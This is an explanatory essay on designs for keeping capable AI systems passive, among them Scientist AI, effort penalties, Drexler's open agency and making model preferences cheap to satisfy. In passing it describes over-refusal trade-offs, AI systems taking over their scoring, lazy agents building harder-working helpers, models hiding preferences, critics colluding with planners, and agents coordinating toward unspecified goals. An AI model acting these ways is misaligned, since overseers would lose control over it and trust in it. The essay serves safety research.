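An obedient AI won't necessarily refuse harmful tasks. OpenAI said in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, didn't reliably refuse them. Developers have since put much more effort into refusals, but Bengio notes that people found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months.

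Carlsmith argues that on the classic account of AI risk, even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would take over, because it could do more good with more power. The future might then go well, but people would no longer control it, and nobody could correct the AI's goals if they were slightly wrong. An unmotivated system is safer in this respect because a person can always give it a different instruction.

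A system that refuses will also make mistakes. Suppose ten out of a million requests are serious attempts to do harm. If the system refuses nearly all of those and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the rest, it will turn away about ten dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. This may well be worth it if the ten could lead to an epidemic, since most of the people wrongly refused will lose only a little time. But some of them may be vaccine researchers, and refusing them could do more harm.

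Carlsmith's preferred solution is to restrict an AI's own actions without giving it a long-term goal of making the world better. An AI with a restriction against lying would refuse any action that involves lying. It wouldn't try to reduce the total number of lies, and might refuse to tell one lie now even if that meant telling five later. Such a restriction is compatible with strict passivity, since refusing takes no initiative. It also gives the AI much less reason to seek power than a goal of preventing harm would.

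This approach can fail because the system may not detect that a request is part of a harmful plan. Someone who wants to poison a reservoir could ask on different days for a map of the water supply, the guards' working hours and advice on handling a chemical. Each request could have an innocent purpose, and a system that keeps no memory between requests can't connect them. Its developers could let it keep records and investigate suspicious users, but it would then be monitoring people without being asked.

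## Whether a capable system can be kept passive

Customer demand and reinforcement learning both tend to make AI more active, so people who want the benefits of a passive system will probably have to deliberately keep it passive. They could train it to put in less effort, build it only to predict, or split its work among limited roles. They could also accept that the system wants something and make sure the system gets it.

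### Training a system to try less hard

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models persistent, and they could also use it to make them less persistent. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes how developers could create practice tasks that penalise a system for doing more than a problem requires, or for persisting when a problem would take too much effort.

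Suppose a travel assistant earns 100 points for finding a ticket within the user's budget and loses one point for each minute it works. It has a 90% chance of success after five minutes of searching and a 99% chance after ten hours. The short search is worth 90 − 5 = 85 points on average and the long one 99 − 600 = −501, so the assistant stops after five minutes. The same penalty would make it give up on curing a disease, which might take thousands of hours. Developers could offer more points for hard problems, but that would reward the persistence they wanted to avoid.

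Yudkowsky and Soares object that a lazy system may find it easiest to build a harder-working one. Suppose the assistant can spend 20 minutes setting up a helper that searches for ten hours, and the helper's minutes don't count against the assistant's score. For one booking, building the helper scores 99 − 20 = 79 points, less than the 85 the assistant gets by doing the work itself. For two bookings, the assistant still sets up the helper only once, so it scores 198 − 20 = 178 points, more than the 170 it gets by doing the work itself.

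The helper is therefore worth building only if the assistant cares about the second booking. An unmotivated system doesn't plan for requests it hasn't received, but one long project could include enough similar steps to justify a helper. Developers could also count the helper's minutes. This is easy if the helper runs on the company's computers, but harder if the assistant hires a person or uses another company's AI.

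In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the objection to a system that doesn't mind work but stops once the job is done. They say such a system would have no qualms about building a harder-working AI or turning itself into one. But that doesn't give it a reason to do so. If a system takes the first adequate plan it finds, its choice depends on which plans it considers first. It probably wouldn't start by considering building a new AI to book a flight, but it would be more likely to for a large programming job, since some coding agents can already start other agents with a single command.

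Their main argument is that "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for a mind's planning than pushing a little, stopping, and not building anything that pushes harder. They therefore expect training to produce only a "surface patch" of laziness, which wouldn't last until the system was capable enough to cure cancer. This is a judgement about how minds work, which they call a recurring lesson of research on the problem without citing a study.

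The judgement is somewhat plausible. A stopping rule can be very simple when it limits one measurable thing, as in the program that tries a thousand values and keeps the best. It is much harder to write a rule that covers every way of getting more done, including ways nobody has thought of. A system that tried to do exactly the right amount might also keep checking whether it had, like Bostrom's paperclip counter.

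Evidence from existing models is mixed. Everitt and colleagues' results suggest that training can produce low effort even when nobody intends it, but later models are persistent, which suggests that further training can remove the low effort fairly easily. Neither finding tests the prediction about systems far more capable than people. Researchers could test a smaller version of the prediction by training a model with effort penalties and seeing whether it starts giving work to helpers whose effort isn't penalized.

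Another option is to limit how unusual a plan can be. In a method called quantilization, a system ranks the plans people ordinarily use, weighted by how often they use them, and picks at random from the top 1%. It is then at most 100 times as likely as a person to choose any given plan. If one person in a billion would choose a disastrous plan, the system would choose it at most once in ten million times. But the system would rarely find a plan like AlphaGo's surprising move, and the protection weakens if it makes thousands of such choices in a row.

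### A system built to explain and predict

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, Bengio and colleagues say they want to build a system, called Scientist AI, that has no goals, however hard it works. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but would only report probabilities and explanations.

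It has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Suppose someone asks whether installing a software patch will crash a payment system. There is a 90% chance that the patch affects only one program, in which case the risk of a crash is 1%. There is a 10% chance that an older program depends on the code the patch removes, in which case the risk is 50%. The inference machine should answer

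0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6%. A system that used only the most likely theory would say 1%.

Scientist AI would also treat text differently than a language model does. If someone writes "the patch is safe" on a forum, a language model learns to predict sentences like that. Scientist AI would record that a particular person wrote this on a particular date, and would estimate separately whether the patch is safe, because the writer may have been mistaken or may have been selling the patch. This is meant to let the system explain people's goals and lies without copying them, which would block what Drexler calls the mimicry channel.

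Training would use a fixed dataset and never reward the system for what happened after somebody read its answers, so the system would have no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry a hidden plan from one to the next.

Bengio and colleagues add that a theory containing hidden goals would be longer, and that the world model gives longer theories less weight. Making a theory ten bits longer would divide its starting probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This is a good reason to expect few hidden goals in a system that weighs theories perfectly. But a neural network would only approximate the calculation, and its errors might not favour short theories.

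The main drawback is that people or other systems have to carry out the actions. To discover something new, Scientist AI would propose the experiments most likely to settle which theory is right, and people would run or simulate them. It would keep much of the benefit of choosing its own tests, as in the search for the temperature at which a glue fails, but would still be slower than an agent that ran the laboratory itself.

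### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed safety argument for Scientist AI so far in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they try to show that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

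They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with a safety check on its answers, would increase the odds of a specified harm by more than a set factor. Their theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible untrained predictors are grouped by approximate training loss, *R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

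The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is much harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect *C* to be small because training gives the predictor no reward for causing harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, serious harm occurs only if a check on a mental-health chatbot misses 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

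They offer this number only as an illustration, but even so it is probably far too optimistic. Mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated emotional dependence as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason. If 1% of predictors made this error, 1% would be dangerous. The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, so it would still be true, but it would be much less reassuring.

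The argument also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by a lack of data, or the safety of any agent built on top of the predictor. Small risks can also add up. Suppose the check allows any action with less than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. An agent that takes 300 actions just below this limit has about a 26% chance of causing one. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a budget for the total risk, but they leave the details to later work.

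LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the chance of producing a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". That summary is fair, but most of the uncertainty is about those conditions. The researchers haven't finished a method for separating claims from facts and leave experimental tests for future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, there is no good way to compare Scientist AI with a leading language model on ordinary work.

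### Whether a predictor can check an agent

LawZero's first product would check the actions of other companies' agents. The predictor would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks at least one of them. If the chance were too high, it would block the action. *AI Safety* (2026) presents this as one layer of protection, to be used alongside independent verification and other controls.

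Bengio told reporters that the checking system must be at least as smart as the agent. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that if a trustworthy system is just as capable and costs about as much to run, there is little reason to use the untrustworthy one. A weaker, cheaper check may not solve this, since the paper also argues from its theorems that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model.

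One reply is that companies will build agents anyway. Another is that judging an action is sometimes easier than thinking of it. A predictor might tell that a proposed medicine is probably not toxic without being able to invent it. This helps less if the agent is trying to hide the harm. The idea also needs practical testing because it may not work, as the title of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) suggests.

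People could also use a scaffold to turn the predictor itself into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users might do this deliberately or by accident. Whoever controlled the scaffold could then remove the safety check.

### Separate roles for planning, choosing, acting and checking

Drexler proposes dividing a large project among AI services so that no single system does all of it. He explains this services model in a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, which came before his 2019 report of the same name. One service might be a translation program with complete knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, to improve its translations. It would be superintelligent but would only take in and return text. Other services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents with limited tasks, time and resources.

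In a later essay, Drexler calls a combination of such systems an "open agency", and he has since developed the idea as structured agency. If people wanted to build a factory, for example, some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan, and separate agents would carry it out within a budget and a schedule. Other systems would check the results and help people revise the plan.

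Dividing work among separate systems takes more time and coordination than using one agent. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better for tasks that require fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He thinks that large projects already involve different skills and lines of responsibility, so merging everything into one opaque system would gain little. That seems right for a factory that takes five years to build, but less convincing for defending a computer network, because an attack may be over before anyone has compared the plans.

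The checks also need to be independent. Drexler says large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles, and a company might well use one model for everything. Suppose a plan contains a hidden flaw, and each of three critics has an 80% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one notices is 99.2% if the critics are independent, but still only 80% if they are copies that all miss the same flaws.

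### Whether the whole is an agent

A natural objection is that the factory project as a whole is an agent even if none of its parts is. If the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the planners find another, so by Soares's definition the project wants to build the factory.

This is a fair description, but the project wouldn't necessarily resist if people tried to stop it. If the owners cancel the factory, the planners get no further requests, the critics have nothing to review, and the agents' budgets run out. A single system whose goal was to finish the factory could have a reason to prevent the cancellation, but in Drexler's arrangement, a planner has done its job once it delivers a plan, whether or not anyone builds the factory.

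That could change if the company trained all the parts together and rewarded them for finished factories. Planners would earn more reward when their plans got past the critics, and critics would earn more when they let promising plans through despite the risks. Training might then favour parts that worked together to keep projects going. The company could avoid this by rewarding each part for its own work, for example by rewarding critics for the number of real flaws they find, but it might then finish fewer factories.

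Giving agents separate tasks doesn't guarantee that they will keep separate aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had separate exercises. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents in recent incidents "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified". An open agency, as Drexler describes it, would need limits on what its parts can do and whom they can contact. Such limits failed with OpenAI's agents, although people weren't choosing among those agents' plans, as they would in an open agency.

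### Making a system's preferences cheap to satisfy

A system that has goals may still cause little trouble if the goals are easy to satisfy. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model seek a grader's approval, which a company can give at almost no cost. Under one recent proposal, developers would find out what a model wants and give it nearly all of that on every task, unless they caught it undermining their control. They could add a small bonus for good work. The model would then have less reason to go beyond the request, though it still wouldn't be passive.

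Suppose a model wants a score of 1, and honest work on a hard task gets it 0.3 on average. It could instead try to take over the scoring system, which would give it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 30%. If developers guarantee it 0.95 for cooperating, a takeover is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. But if the model thinks there is only an 80% chance that the developers will keep their promise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the threshold falls to 76%.

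Developers could work out how much to offer by giving the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble, and raising the guaranteed reward until the model preferred it. But a model might hide its preferences if it expects people to disapprove of them. When one researcher tried a simple version of this method with Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences. It may not have had any, or it may have learned not to claim any.

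A model that expects nearly full marks will probably put in less effort. For example, it has less reason to try again after a program has failed its tests ten times. Developers could train it to try harder, but it might then care more about the bonus and become harder to satisfy. On work that is hard to check, such as safety research, the results could improve, because the model would have less reason to make poor work look good.

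The plan could backfire if the model had a more ambitious goal as well. Suppose a model mostly wants high scores but has a weaker desire for power. Once its scores are secure, the desire for power could guide more of its choices, although the risk of losing those scores would still make it cautious. Developers would therefore need to be fairly sure the model had no such ambition. Some desires, such as for influence over later models, are also too broad to satisfy task by task. And a system far more powerful than people might be so sure of success that no guarantee would deter it.

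### If a competitor doesn't do the same

These approaches differ in what they cost and in how much evidence supports them:

| Approach | Main cost | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Gives up on hard problems | Models can show low effort, but later training made them more persistent |
| Scientist AI | Leaves the acting to others, or adds a check to every action | A mathematical argument that depends on untested assumptions |
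| Separate roles | Slower decisions and more coordination | Common for small tasks, but largely unproven for dangerous ones |
| Cheap preferences | Possibly less effort | Signs that some models seek approval, but little testing of the remedy |

Separate roles seem the most practical approach for now. Drexler notes that people often use AI this way already, for instance when they ask for several travel plans and then choose one. Scientist AI could protect much better against hidden goals, but only if its assumptions are true.

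A model that makes little effort has the worst commercial prospects, as the complaints about GPT-4 suggest. Gwern's argument about speed also applies to separate roles whenever people have to approve each step. Some preferences might cost so little to satisfy that a company could satisfy them whatever its competitors did, provided the model still worked hard.

Scientist AI has an advantage here, because a company could use it to check its agents without giving them up. But if the check costs as much to run as the agents, it doubles the computing bill, and a competitor that skips it can charge less.

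None of these methods makes a competitor's system passive. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures need support from laws and treaties, though they hope countries will agree more easily if safer AI can provide many of the same benefits. Drexler warns that blocking dangerous goals may take more coordination than people can easily achieve. In an interview with CBS News, Bengio went further and called on companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

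Any such rules would be easier to enforce for some methods than others. An inspector could confirm from a company's records that a check ran before each payment, or that a person chose the plan. It would be much harder to confirm that a model had optimized no more than it should, or that it had stopped seeking a higher score once its score was good enough.
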